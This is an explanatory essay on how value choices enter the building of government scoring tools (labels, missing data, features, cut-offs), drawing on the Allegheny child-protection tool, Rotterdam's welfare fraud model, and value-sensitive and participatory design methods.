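# Value-Sensitive and Participatory Design of Government Algorithms: Values in Data Preparation, Feature Choice and Tuning

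## How a government scoring tool is built and why its settings carry values

Public agencies use scoring tools to decide whose benefit claim to check, which family to investigate and whom to help first. These tools are statistical models that use records the agency already holds to estimate how likely an outcome is for a person or a case. Value-sensitive design is a method of building them that starts with the people who have a stake in the result and turns their values into technical requirements. Participatory design goes further and shares the decisions with affected people, meaning those whom a tool scores and others who bear the consequences, such as their children.

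Whoever builds a scoring tool has to decide how to fill a blank field in a record, which facts about a person may count, and how high a score must be before an official acts. Both design approaches rest on the claim that each of these technical choices favours some people's interests over others', and that a public agency therefore needs a reason for each one.

### From raw records to an official's action

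In an invented example, a city benefits office receives 1,000 applications a month, and 100 of them contain a mistake that would lead to a wrong payment. The staff have time to check 150, so the office asks a builder for a model that picks out the applications most likely to contain such a mistake.

The builder starts with old applications that the office has already checked. Each has a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, which here is whether the checker found a mistake. Some applications lack an income figure, some spell the same employer's name in two ways, and some date from a year with different rules. Preprocessing is the work of preparing these records before fitting a model, such as selecting and cleaning them, filling gaps, grouping values and coding words as numbers. Even for a blank income field, the builder must choose whether to throw the application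 out, fill in the average income, or treat the blank as information about the applicant. The last option may put people with irregular work under more suspicion than people on a payroll.

Next the builder picks the features, the facts about a person or case that the model uses as input, such as household size or the number of earlier applications. Some features are proxies, which stand in for another characteristic, as language skill can for ethnic origin. The builder also chooses the hyperparameters, settings that control how the model learns, such as how complicated a pattern it may pick up. Often a search procedure tries many values and keeps the best, but the builder designs the search and decides what counts as best. A fitting procedure then finds the weights that most closely reproduce the labels on the old applications. The builder leaves some applications out of this step to test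 the model afterwards.

The finished model turns each new application into a score. The office sets a cut-off score and flags any application above it. It also chooses what the official will see, such as a number, a colour, a warning or a list of reasons. The official then decides whether to check the application. The whole sequence, from raw records to this decision, is called the pipeline.

Suppose the office flags 150 applications, and 60 of them turn out to contain a mistake. The other figures follow by subtraction.

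| | Contains a mistake | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Several measures come out of this one table, and they differ mainly in the group that serves as the denominator.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all applications that contain a mistake | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
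| Sensitivity | Of the applications with a mistake, the share flagged | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| False positive rate | Of the correct applications, the share flagged | 90 / 900 = 10% |
| False discovery rate | Of the flagged applications, the share that are correct | 90 / 150 = 60% |
| False positive share | Of all applications, the share wrongly flagged | 90 / 1,000 = 9% |

A press officer could truthfully say that the tool flags only one in ten applicants who filled in the form correctly, while a lawyer for those applicants could truthfully say that six in ten flags are wrong. The false discovery rate also depends on how common mistakes are. If only 50 of the 1,000 applications contained a mistake, a tool with the same sensitivity and false positive rate would flag 30 correctly and 95 wrongly, raising the false discovery rate from 60% to 76%. A tool for detecting something rare will produce mostly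 false alarms unless its false positive rate is very low.

Builders often quote another figure, the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random true case above a random untrue one. A value of 0.5 means the model does no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC requires no cut-off, so it is convenient for comparing models but nearly useless for working out how many people will get a letter.

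### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Call screeners on the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The county includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million inhabitants. Its tool is one of the most closely studied scoring tools in any government. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe it as the first automated model of its kind in child protection. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built it under contract to the county.

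The tool is used at only one point in the process, when the county decides whether to investigate a reported concern about a child. State staff first classify the report. If it alleges abuse as state law defines it, the county must investigate regardless of the score. The county can choose whether to investigate the remaining reports, which are mostly about neglect. These made up 82% of all reports in the period covered by Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). For these, the screener reviews the allegation and the county's records on the people named in it, runs the tool, and recommends either investigating ("screening in") or not investigating ("screening out"). A supervisor then makes the final decision.

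The tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The software converts that probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each step on the scale holds a twentieth of the past cases that the builders used for comparison, so a 20 means that the child ranks in the top 5%. Even so, fewer than half of the people with the highest score are later removed from home, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, the audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). If a report concerns several children, the screener gets only the highest of their scores.

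At the two ends of the scale, the software shows a label instead of the number. Under the rules the county described in 2024, a score of 18 or more with a child under 16 in the household is labeled "high-risk protocol", and the software defaults to an investigation. A score of 12 or less with every child at least seven years old is labeled "low-risk protocol", and the software defaults to no investigation. Supervisors can override either default, and the county reports that they do so regularly. Once the county has decided to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score.

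The tool has changed considerably while keeping the same name. Version 1, which ran until November 2018, was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts and converts the sum into a probability. It used 71 features chosen from about 800. A second model within Version 1 predicted whether someone would report the same child again. The builders dropped that model because repeated calls may reflect a custody dispute and because Black children are more over-represented in reports than at any later stage, according to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, their account of Version 2 (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019). Version 2 added birth records and the allegation itself, left out public benefit records, and switched to LASSO, a kind of regression that discards features which add little. It kept 126 variables. The ACLU's auditors found an updated Version 2 in use in 2021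 and a Version 3 in 2023.

On its undated web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the tool in the present tense, as one that county staff use, and the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". That wording is looser than the model, which predicts removal by a court. A child can suffer harm without being removed. The builders call removal a proxy for severe maltreatment, since nobody has a record of the maltreatment itself.

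Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, rebuilt and retested Version 1 because they had found two errors in the original test. The more damaging error was that siblings from the same report could appear in both the training and test records. Siblings tend to share the same outcome, so the training records revealed some of the test answers. The builders had originally published an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78, and the corrected AUC was 0.74. With a cut-off that flags the top quarter of scores, sensitivity was 54% and the false positive rate was 20%.

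At those two rates, most of the tool's flags would be wrong, because the base rate of removal is low. Of the children whom the county investigated, 13% were out of their homes within two years. Among 1,000 such children, 130 would be removed, and the tool would flag about 70 of them. It would also flag about 174 of the other 870, so roughly 71% of its flags would fall on children whom no court removed. Some of those families may well have needed help, so "wrong" here means only that the child was not removed.

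None of this shows whether screeners decide better with the tool than without it. Before 2016, according to the county's review, they sent almost half of the lowest-risk reports for investigation and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones, though "risk" here is presumably the model's own estimate. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared reports about Black and white children before and after the tool arrived, and found that the gap in investigation rates shrank by 31% and the gap in removals within three months by about 48%. This is respectable evidence, partly because the removal comparison uses reports that the county had to investigate anyway as a control group. However, two of the study's three authors built the tool, and the estimates have changed since a 2023 draft, which the county's review quotes as finding a 73% reduction in the removal gap.

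Officials also filter what a model produces. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored mid-range scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and rarely changed a decision to fit the score. In Allegheny, a technical fault in the first year showed screeners some wrong scores, but according to the county's review, their decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones on the screen. A setting deep in the pipeline may therefore matter less than its builder supposes. It probably matters most near the top of the scale, where a score triggers a default.

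### Inductive risk, and the case for reporting bare probabilities

Philosophers of science explained why technical judgements carry values well before anyone scored hotline calls. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in his 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We demand more evidence for the first because an error there could kill people. The risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence is called inductive risk.

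Flagging an application is an acceptance of that sort, since the office acts as though the application contained a mistake. Suppose the benefits office lowers its cut-off and flags 300 applications instead of 150, and finds 80 mistakes instead of 60. It has caught 20 more, and it has put 130 more people with correct applications through a check. Statistics supplies both numbers. Whether the exchange is worth making depends on what a check does to a family waiting for money and what a wrong payment costs the public, and a builder who picks either cut-off has taken a position on that. (There is a formula linking the cut-off to the two costs, which belongs with the discussion of cut-offs.)

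Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) and *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). In one of Douglas's cases, pathologists classified slides of rat liver in experiments on whether dioxin causes cancer, and some slides were borderline. If pathologists tend to call those slides cancerous, dioxin looks more dangerous than if they tend to call them noncancerous, even before anyone runs a statistical test. Biddle's *On Predicting Recidivism* (2020) extends this reasoning to machine learning, mainly using the case of tools that predict reoffending. Biddle argues that people who build such a system must make trade-offs that reflect values, much as people do when they decide without a machine.

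Richard Jeffrey had given Rudner a good answer in 1956. He argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let whoever must act combine that probability with their own view of what is at stake. No single standard of acceptance would suit every decision anyway, because the same hypothesis may inform several. The evidence that a vaccine is safe might be strong enough for treating animals but too weak for treating children. With a scoring tool, the analyst would report that an application has a 40% chance of containing a mistake, and officials answerable to the public would decide what to do about it. Allegheny County describes its tool in much this way, as information that supports a screener's judgement.

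Rudner had anticipated this argument and replied that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey disagreed, holding that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it. Building a scoring tool involves value-laden choices whichever of them is right, because the builder faces those choices before there is any probability to report.

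Vaithianathan and colleagues give an example from Version 1 of the Allegheny tool. A child might score 12 on the model that predicted removal and 15 on the model that predicted another report. Version 1 would have shown the screener a 15. Version 2, which predicted only removal, would have shown a 12 if nothing else had changed. Both scores can be correct because they measure the risk of different outcomes, and the builders had to decide which outcome the hotline should consider. The benefits office faces the same decision. If 30 of its 100 mistakes would cost the applicant money and 70 would cost the city money, a model trained on the label "any mistake" may lead to checks that bring people payments they had missed. A model trained on "overpayment" wouldn't be trained to find those 30 mistakes. The analyst has to choose between these labels even if the tool reports only probabilities.

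A builder can't avoid value judgments by simply taking whatever predicts best, as a defender of Jeffrey might suggest, because the builder can measure prediction only against a label, and the label is part of what is in dispute. Builders also consider more than accuracy. When Vaithianathan and colleagues chose the method for Version 2, they looked at accuracy among the high-risk cases that county policy focused on, whether the tool was equally accurate for Black and other children, and how easily the county could maintain it. These are sensible considerations, but no calculation determines how much weight each should get.

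A better reply on Jeffrey's behalf is that analysts could also leave these earlier choices to officials, by showing them what follows from each. That seems right, but it concedes that values also enter before the last step. Jeffrey's proposal still has practical merit, because a tool that shows probabilities lets officials choose the cut-off, which is already fixed in a tool that shows only flags. Inductive risk is an argument about what a setting can do. How much a given setting does has to be measured, and some will turn out to change almost nothing.

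### Why public agencies owe reasons, and what happens when they buy

A film-recommendation service also trades one kind of error against another, but few people ask it to justify this because its customers can leave. A parent named in a hotline report cannot choose a different hotline and never agreed to be scored. The score uses records from jails, juvenile probation and behavioural health services. Chouldechova and colleagues concede that poor families will typically have more data on file simply because they are poor and on welfare. People who can afford a private therapist have fewer records in these systems.

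Government also differs in that the law expects it to explain its decisions. American courts can set aside an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious" if it isn't based on a reasoned decision. In *Procurement as Policy*, the legal scholars Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) apply that standard to machine learning. They argue that choosing what to predict, which training data and model to use, and how to balance false positives against false negatives means making policy. An agency that wrote the same policy into a regulation would have to consult experts, hear the public and give reasons, but when it buys the policy as part of software, it follows purchasing rules, which exist to secure a good price and fair competition among bidders. Under those rules, usually only companies that lost the contract can challenge the decision.

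Most agencies buy their AI tools. Senator Gary Peters told a hearing in 2023 that commercial vendors had supplied over half of the AI tools in federal agencies. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) cites his statement along with expert estimates that the share is even higher in states and cities.

Mulligan and Bamberger's leading example is a Wisconsin criminal case in which the court used COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing a man named Loomis. Wisconsin law forbids judges to consider gender in sentencing. The state said that the software compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender, but no court at any stage of the appeals could establish how gender entered the score. Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that Wisconsin had left the question to the vendor. They infer this partly because they found no record that officials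 had ever discussed it. The missing record is also a large part of their complaint, because the question was constitutional and affected thousands of sentences.

Mulligan and Bamberger also draw on a survey by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Most of the agencies had no access to the algorithm or to how the vendor had developed it, and most had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that administrative law should treat such design choices as policymaking, with expert advice, public participation and a written justification, at least where a choice limits what the agency can do later or settles a question of values. Applying this process to every default in a software package would halt development, so the proposal depends on separating the settings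 that matter from those that don't.

Allegheny County was the only jurisdiction in the survey that could produce its algorithm, with the weight of every factor and an account of its development. It had run an open competition, hired university researchers instead of a software company, held community meetings and commissioned an ethical review. Even so, Chouldechova and colleagues write that the choice of a scale from 1 to 20 "was not a principled decision". The ACLU's auditors also point to a footnote in the builders' 2017 report, where the builders described the threshold for letting a feature into the model as "rather arbitrary" and the product of trial and error. The auditors note that this threshold could have determined whether a parent's psychiatric diagnosis, or a history of eligibility for public benefits, affected the family's chance of an investigation.

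## Identifying the people affected and turning their values into requirements

To justify a threshold by more than trial and error, a builder has to find out whom it affects and what those people care about. Value-sensitive design is a procedure for doing this, which Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington have been developing since the mid-1990s. Their early projects dealt with technologies such as web browsers and city-planning software, so a builder of scoring tools has to adapt the procedure somewhat.

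### Stakeholders and investigations

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as anything that a person or group considers important in life. They distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. Designers tend to neglect indirect stakeholders. For example, many designed computerised medical records around insurers, hospitals and doctors, with too little regard for patients' privacy. In the invented benefits office, the officials who read the flags are direct stakeholders. The applicants are indirect stakeholders even though the tool scores them, so a builder who interviewed only users would miss them.

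Almost anyone can count as an indirect stakeholder, so Friedman and colleagues advise giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, add that designers should justify leaving a group out as well as including one. An applicant's young children can't take part, so they need an advocate. Designers then list how the system could help or harm each group and identify which value each harm affects.

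Value-sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation. Conceptual investigation is desk work, such as deciding what "investigated without cause" means. Empirical investigation studies people through interviews, surveys or observation, and includes checking whether they act as they say they do. Technical investigation studies the system, for instance by counting how many correct applications each possible cut-off would flag.

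A project goes through these investigations more than once. Friedman and colleagues began their study of web browsers by defining informed consent as requiring, among other things, that people learn of the likely harms and benefits and can refuse. They then compared five years of browsers with this definition. In both 1995 and 1999, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a visitor, without telling the user. The team redesigned a browser to show cookies as they arrived. Trials of the redesign led them to add minimal distraction to the definition, because people who face constant requests for consent may stop paying attention to them. A benefits office might likewise learn from applicants that the worst part of a check is the weeks without money, and revise its idea of a harmful error.

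### From a value to a pipeline setting

Interviews produce statements like "nobody should be marked for life", which developers can't implement directly. In *Translating values into design requirements* (2013), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, proposed a "values hierarchy" for turning values into requirements. It has a value at the top, then norms that spell out what respecting the value means in a given context, then design requirements specific enough to build to. One of his examples, which the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) describes, is housing for hens. Animal welfare is the value, enough living space is a norm, and at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen is a requirement.

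The institute's blogger complained that the diagram leaves out the step of choosing a definition of the value. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) shows how much that choice matters. A health app should collect as little data as possible if privacy means secrecy, but it may collect more if privacy means control, as long as users decide who sees what. The hierarchy also works from the bottom up. Someone judging a finished tool can ask what each setting is for, and should re-examine any setting that nobody can explain.

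In the benefits office, the value behind "nobody should be marked for life" might be a fresh start. A norm would be that old trouble shouldn't count against an applicant, and a requirement would be that the model uses no record older than five years. The builder meets this requirement by adding a time window to a feature, so "earlier overpayments" becomes "overpayments in the five years before this application". If someone applies in 2026 after overpayments in 2016 and 2024, the feature counts only the one from 2024.

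An overpayment from 2019 may have produced a repayment record in 2023, so the builder has to decide which of the two dates the window applies to. The window also removes old records that would help an applicant, such as a decade of correct applications. If the official can still open the full file, the 2016 overpayment may influence the decision anyway, so the requirement also has to cover which records the official can see.

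"Nobody should be investigated without cause" can become a ceiling on the false positive share, the percentage of all applicants whom the office wrongly flags, which is now 9%. Suppose the office sets a ceiling of 5%. It raises the cut-off until the tool flags 90 applications, 45 with a mistake and 45 without. The false positive share falls to 4.5%, but sensitivity falls from 60% to 45%, so the office misses 15 more mistakes each month. The ceiling has to hold within each group as well as overall. If 20 of the 45 wrongly flagged applications came from a language minority with 100 applicants, that minority's false positive share would be 20%.

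This measure is easier to calculate than the false positive rate. The office knows how many people applied, and because it checks every application it flags, it also knows how many flags were wrong. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many of the unchecked applications were correct.

But the ceiling covers only one meaning of "without cause". A tool that flagged 20 applications and found 4 mistakes would have a false positive share of 1.6%, but 80% of its flags would be wrong. An applicant who got one of those letters could fairly say the office had little cause to send it. If that is what people meant in the interviews, the office needs a limit on the false discovery rate, either in place of the ceiling or in addition to it.

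The table sets out these two chains and adds two more for other parts of the pipeline. The figures are illustrative.

| What people want | Requirement | Pipeline setting | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody should be marked for life | No record older than five years counts | Time window on features built from past events | Add a six-year-old overpayment to a test record; the score must stay the same |
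| Nobody should be investigated without cause | The tool wrongly flags at most 5% of applicants in any group | Cut-off | Count the correct applications among those flagged, group by group |
| Missing paperwork is not a sign of dishonesty | A blank income field scores no worse than an average income | Method of filling gaps | Blank the field in test records and compare the scores |
| A person should decide | No flag starts a check by itself | Display and default action | Try to start a check without an official's recorded reason |

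### An adaptation to algorithms, tried on Wikipedia

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, turned the approach into five steps for algorithms: study the stakeholders, build prototypes, agree with the community on how to work together, deploy and revise the tool, and evaluate it. The evaluation covers the tool's accuracy, whether people accept it, and how it affects them. They tested the steps on a tool that recommended new members to WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who look after Wikipedia's articles on a topic such as military history.

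The team put questions to 23 of these groups, and 59 members from 17 of them replied. Several answers directly shaped the tool's settings. Organisers disliked the idea of automatic invitations, so the tool only recommended editors and an organiser decided whom to invite. Organisers also preferred experienced editors, but Wikipedia as a whole needed to keep its beginners. The team therefore ranked editors with 5 to 99 edits separately from those with 100 to 999, so that the experienced ones wouldn't push the beginners off the list. After the first batch, organisers noticed that some of the recommended editors had vandalised articles, so the team added a filter.

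Over six months the tool made 385 recommendations and organisers sent 100 invitations, at nearly equal rates for experienced editors (34%) and beginners (32%). Most newcomers' activity in a project drops off quickly. Among experienced newcomers, it fell by 19% for those an organiser invited and by 62% for comparable editors who received nothing. The separate ranking gave beginners a nearly equal chance of an invitation, but invitations made no detectable difference to their activity. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the result for experienced editors may only show that organisers picked the keenest candidates.

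They also acknowledge that they found it hard to explain the algorithms well enough for people to give useful feedback, and that they know of no general way to turn such feedback into settings or to combine the conflicting values of many people. Their opening survey went only to organisers. They relied on earlier research for the newcomers' point of view, even though newcomers were the people the tool ranked.

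 For the newcomers' point of view the team relied on earlier research, although newcomers were the people whom the tool ranked.

### Values in New York's child-welfare rules

An agency's own rules are another source of values. Rodriguez, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Justice*, studied child-welfare policy in New York State to see what justice means in practice. They studied policy because child-welfare workers treat it as paramount, and so are likely to sideline a tool that relies on a new definition of fairness, even a better one.

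The team analyzed 379 state policies, collected as of 2020. They first ran a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, and used its output to start a list of themes. People then coded the policies by hand. The team kept 5,746 excerpts on themes relevant to child protection, and two senior researchers spent nine months in 2024 deriving principles of justice from them. Finally, the team used a language model to search for the 20 excerpts closest in meaning to each principle, and two of the researchers reviewed the results.

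Rodriguez and colleagues report thirteen principles, though their table defines only twelve, and two of those have different names in the table of examples. Transparency, accountability, equity and fairness are familiar from debates about algorithms. Others belong more to family life, such as respect for a family's religion, a child's freedom to refuse, ties of kinship, and the claims parents and children have on each other. Fairness in these rules means a decision that suits the child's situation, which is a different goal from equalising error rates between groups.

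The study applies the principles to Birth Match, a tool that flags a newborn if a parent has previously lost parental rights or has another child in foster care. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the tool serves accountability and protection from harm but neglects family rights, kinship and transparency. As they describe it, the tool counts a loss of rights no matter how long ago it happened. That conflicts with one of their eight design guidelines, under which builders should treat the people in the data as actors whose past does not dictate their future. The five-year window is one way to apply this guideline.

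Another guideline, that builders should temper a tendency towards "type II errors", is risky to follow as written. In statistics a type II error is a missed case, but the surrounding argument is about needless intrusion into families, which results from false alarms. A builder who took the guideline literally would lower the cut-off, so more families would be investigated.

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they covered one state, left out case law, guidance documents and federal policy, and did not include the views of people who had been through the system. The last gap seems the most serious, because rules record what lawmakers and officials wanted, and a parent may object to that. The rules also don't show how caseworkers apply them. The computer search is a limited check because the researchers chose the search phrases. For "protecting from exposure to harm", these were "equitable,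 impartial, dispassionate, objective", which have little to do with harm.

### Objections and replies

Critics have long complained that value-sensitive design has no moral basis for deciding which values count, and others that it assumes too many universal values. Van de Poel replies to both that designers work amid moral disagreement, so the method shouldn't be tied to one moral theory. He also denies that designers should simply adopt whatever stakeholders want, since some people consider it important to treat other races differently. He thinks stakeholders' values need scrutiny, and suggests doing this through joint moral deliberation. Jacobs and Huldtgren argue that this isn't enough and that the method also needs a "mid-level" ethical theory. Van de Poel's reply is reasonable as philosophy, but it gives a benefits office little guidance when the deliberation ends in disagreement.

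Conflicts between values raise a similar difficulty. In *A robot with human values*, Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues tried the method on a farm robot. It broadened the engineers' view of what the robot had to satisfy, but it was unclear about what to do when values conflicted. Defenders can reply that designers can set a minimum for each value, redefine a requirement, or look for a new design that removes the conflict. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* includes van de Poel's example of this last strategy, the Oosterschelde barrier in the Netherlands. A closed dam would have protected the land but destroyed a saltwater ecosystem, so engineers built a barrier that closes only in severe weather. Similarly, a benefits office could respond to a flag first with a phone call and continue payment in the meantime. It would still face a trade-off between missed mistakes and false alarms,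 but a false alarm would do less damage.

In another technique, value dams and flows, designers drop any option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly oppose, then favour the remaining options that many people like. Projects have used a threshold of around 7 to 10%, though Friedman and colleagues call the right figure an open question in their 2017 survey. With a scoring tool, the result depends heavily on who is in the sample. If 200 people respond and only 10 of them have ever been through a check, all 10 could object and still make up only 5%, which is below that threshold.

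Designers may also read their own values into the people they study. Jacobs and Huldtgren cite an earlier critique by Muller and Alan Borning, one of the method's founders, which found that designers often leave their own values unstated and so claim a moral authority they haven't earned. The 2017 survey incorporates this criticism. It recommends that designers describe their own backgrounds and keep three lists of values: those the project has publicly committed to, their own, and those of the stakeholders. In one city-planning project, the designers favoured protecting the environment, but the project was committed to even-handedness, so the team scheduled regular reviews to check for bias. Such disclosure helps outsiders spot bias, although the designers still write the lists themselves.

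Van de Poel concedes that he knows of few good examples in which designers applied such an approach to several values from start to finish and then had the result systematically evaluated. He also sees no good method yet for validating that a design embodies the intended values. When a listener asked whether someone who cares about hens should design a battery cage at all, he accepted that his approach doesn't cover what to build. A public agency faces that question first, and a careful set of requirements can make it easier to skip.

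### Who decides in participatory design

In value-sensitive design, the builder may still write the requirements, even after interviewing hundreds of applicants. Participatory design, a tradition closely associated with Scandinavia, brings the people affected into the design work itself. For the five-year window, a builder using value-sensitive design would hear that nobody should be marked for life, propose five years, and ask applicants whether that seemed acceptable. In participatory design, the applicants would help choose the number. They might settle on three years, or decide that past overpayments shouldn't count at all.

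The two approaches overlap in practice. Friedman and colleagues credit participatory design with ways of evening out power between groups, and the later survey includes design sessions with homeless young people, service providers and police officers. An agency can also consult a standing council but still make the decision itself, as Amsterdam did with its welfare check. To judge who held power in a project, it is therefore more useful to ask which decisions participants could have overturned than what the project called its method. On Wikipedia, organisers could turn down any recommended editor, but the researchers made the final decisions about the matching rules and who could appear in the list.

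## Preparing the data: outcomes, gaps and categories

Builders usually prepare the records for a scoring tool before anyone asks affected people about it. Outsiders rarely see the choices made during this preparation, because the finished tool displays a score but not the records behind it.

### Choosing the outcome

The benefits office has already had to choose between the labels "any mistake" and "overpayment". It must also decide whether the label should separate errors from dishonesty. Suppose 8 of the 100 mistakes each month are deliberate. The label "deliberate false statement" would suit a fraud unit, but the builder would have only 8 examples a month, and someone would have to judge the applicant's intent in each. "Any mistake" provides 100 examples and is easier to establish. But if the model catches deliberate and innocent mistakes at the same rate, only about 5 of its 150 flags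 will concern a deliberate one. "Any mistake" is therefore the wrong label if the office sends all 150 flags to fraud investigators.

The Dutch city of Rotterdam chose a broad label. Between 2017 and 2021 it used a machine-learning model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. It investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent two years obtaining the model and its source code. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts instead, but the file containing the charts also contained the actual records, without names.

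Each past case had the label "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and "yes" included unintentional breaches of the rules. The city told Lighthouse Reports that recipients must by law report changes in their household or finances, and that it wanted to find such changes before a wrong payment grew into a large debt. That would be a sensible purpose for a tool that corrects payments, and a broad label suits it. The label fits badly, though, with what could happen to recipients who were flagged. Some only had to show documents, but others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

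A builder can test a label by reading, say, fifty old files marked "yes" and asking whether each would justify the action that a flag will trigger. The builder can also check whether the label records an official's reaction instead of the applicant's situation. If two district offices each find ten mistakes, and one cuts the payment in all ten cases and the other in five, the label "payment cut" makes the first district's applicants look twice as risky. The label "mistake found" would treat the districts alike, provided that both offices look equally hard for mistakes.

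### Whose records are in the data

A label exists only for people whom somebody checked. Rotterdam trained its model on past investigations, for which officials had chosen people in very different ways. Some came from a random sample, some from anonymous tips, and others from themed investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The model's earlier flags also went into the training data and so influenced its later ones.

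The resulting training data was unrepresentative of the city's welfare recipients. About half of the people in it had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those the city had picked at random. People under 27 made up 6.9% of recipients, so a representative dataset of that size would have included about 880 of them, but Lighthouse Reports found 52. Yet age was the model's most important input, nearly three times as important as the next, and younger people got higher scores.

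If investigators select people unevenly, groups that break rules at the same rate can look different in the training data. In an invented city, 200 women and 200 men receive welfare, and 20% of each group have broken a rule. Tips lead investigators to 50 women, of whom 25 have broken a rule. A themed investigation covers 100 men chosen without regard to their conduct, of whom 20 have broken a rule. In the training data, 50% of the women and 20% of the men are rule-breakers, so a model will estimate that women are more than twice as likely as men to break a rule. Lighthouse Reports thought something like this was very likely in Rotterdam but couldn't say which groups it affected, because the city withheld the labels.

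The most direct remedy is to train only on a random sample. At Rotterdam's base rate, checking 500 people at random would produce about 105 positive cases, which is few for a model with 315 inputs, and would put about 395 people through a check that found nothing. A less demanding compromise is to train on all the data but test only on the random sample, so that at least the error rates reflect the real population. In either case, the builder should compare the training data with the full caseload by age, district and language before fitting the model.

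The city's evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. If random checks find 21 breaches per 100 people, the model would find about 32. Lighthouse Reports then made two copies of the training data, giving everyone poor Dutch in the first and good Dutch in the second. When it ran both through the model, people in the first copy were flagged 2.2 times as often. The test shows that poor Dutch raised a person's score, but not how many of the flags were wrong, and it used the same unrepresentative records.

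Rotterdam paused the model in 2021. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED report that government-backed auditors had warned of biased outputs and found that recipients could not tell whether the model had flagged them. The city had a script to check whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status, but never ran it. Rotterdam accepted the journalists' main findings and said it had changed the inputs four times before giving up.

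### Filling or deleting blanks

Suppose 200 of the benefits office's 1,000 applicants are migrants. The employment history is blank for 60 of the migrants, perhaps because they worked abroad, and for 40 of the other 800. The builder can handle these 100 blanks in at least five ways.

| Method | Effect in the example | In its favour | How a bad result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete incomplete records | Migrants fall from 200 of 1,000 (20%) to 140 of 900 (15.6%) | Simple, and invents nothing | A group's share shrinks between the raw and the cleaned data |
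| Fill in "never worked" | Marks 30% of migrants and 5% of the others as never having worked | Keeps everyone in the data | One group has the filled-in value far more often |
| Fill in the most common value | Gives 100 people the history of a typical applicant, who is not a migrant | Keeps everyone, and a blank rarely counts against anyone | Real histories, once someone asks for them, look different |
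| Estimate from similar applicants | Gives each person a history that fits their other details | Usually closer to the truth | The estimates are worse for groups with few complete records |
| Treat "blank" as its own category | 60 of the 100 people in the category are migrants | Admits that the office doesn't know | The category works as a proxy for being a migrant |

The second method is the most harmful here, because it treats missing information as a fact about the applicant, and does so six times as often for migrants. Deleting incomplete applications from the training data only postpones the problem, because the office still needs a rule for new applications with blanks when the tool goes live. The office could also telephone the 100 people and ask for the missing information.

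Whether a calculation can fill the gap properly depends on why the field is blank, and statisticians distinguish three cases. If a scanner skipped pages at random, the blanks are "missing completely at random", and the remaining records are a fair sample. If migrants leave the field blank more often than others, but their work history doesn't affect whether they do, the blanks are "missing at random", meaning that the gaps depend only on recorded facts. A builder can then estimate a migrant's history from the histories of migrants who answered. If people who worked informally leave the field blank for that reason, the blanks are "missing not at random". Estimates based on those who answered will then be systematically wrong, and the builder can't detect this from the records alone.

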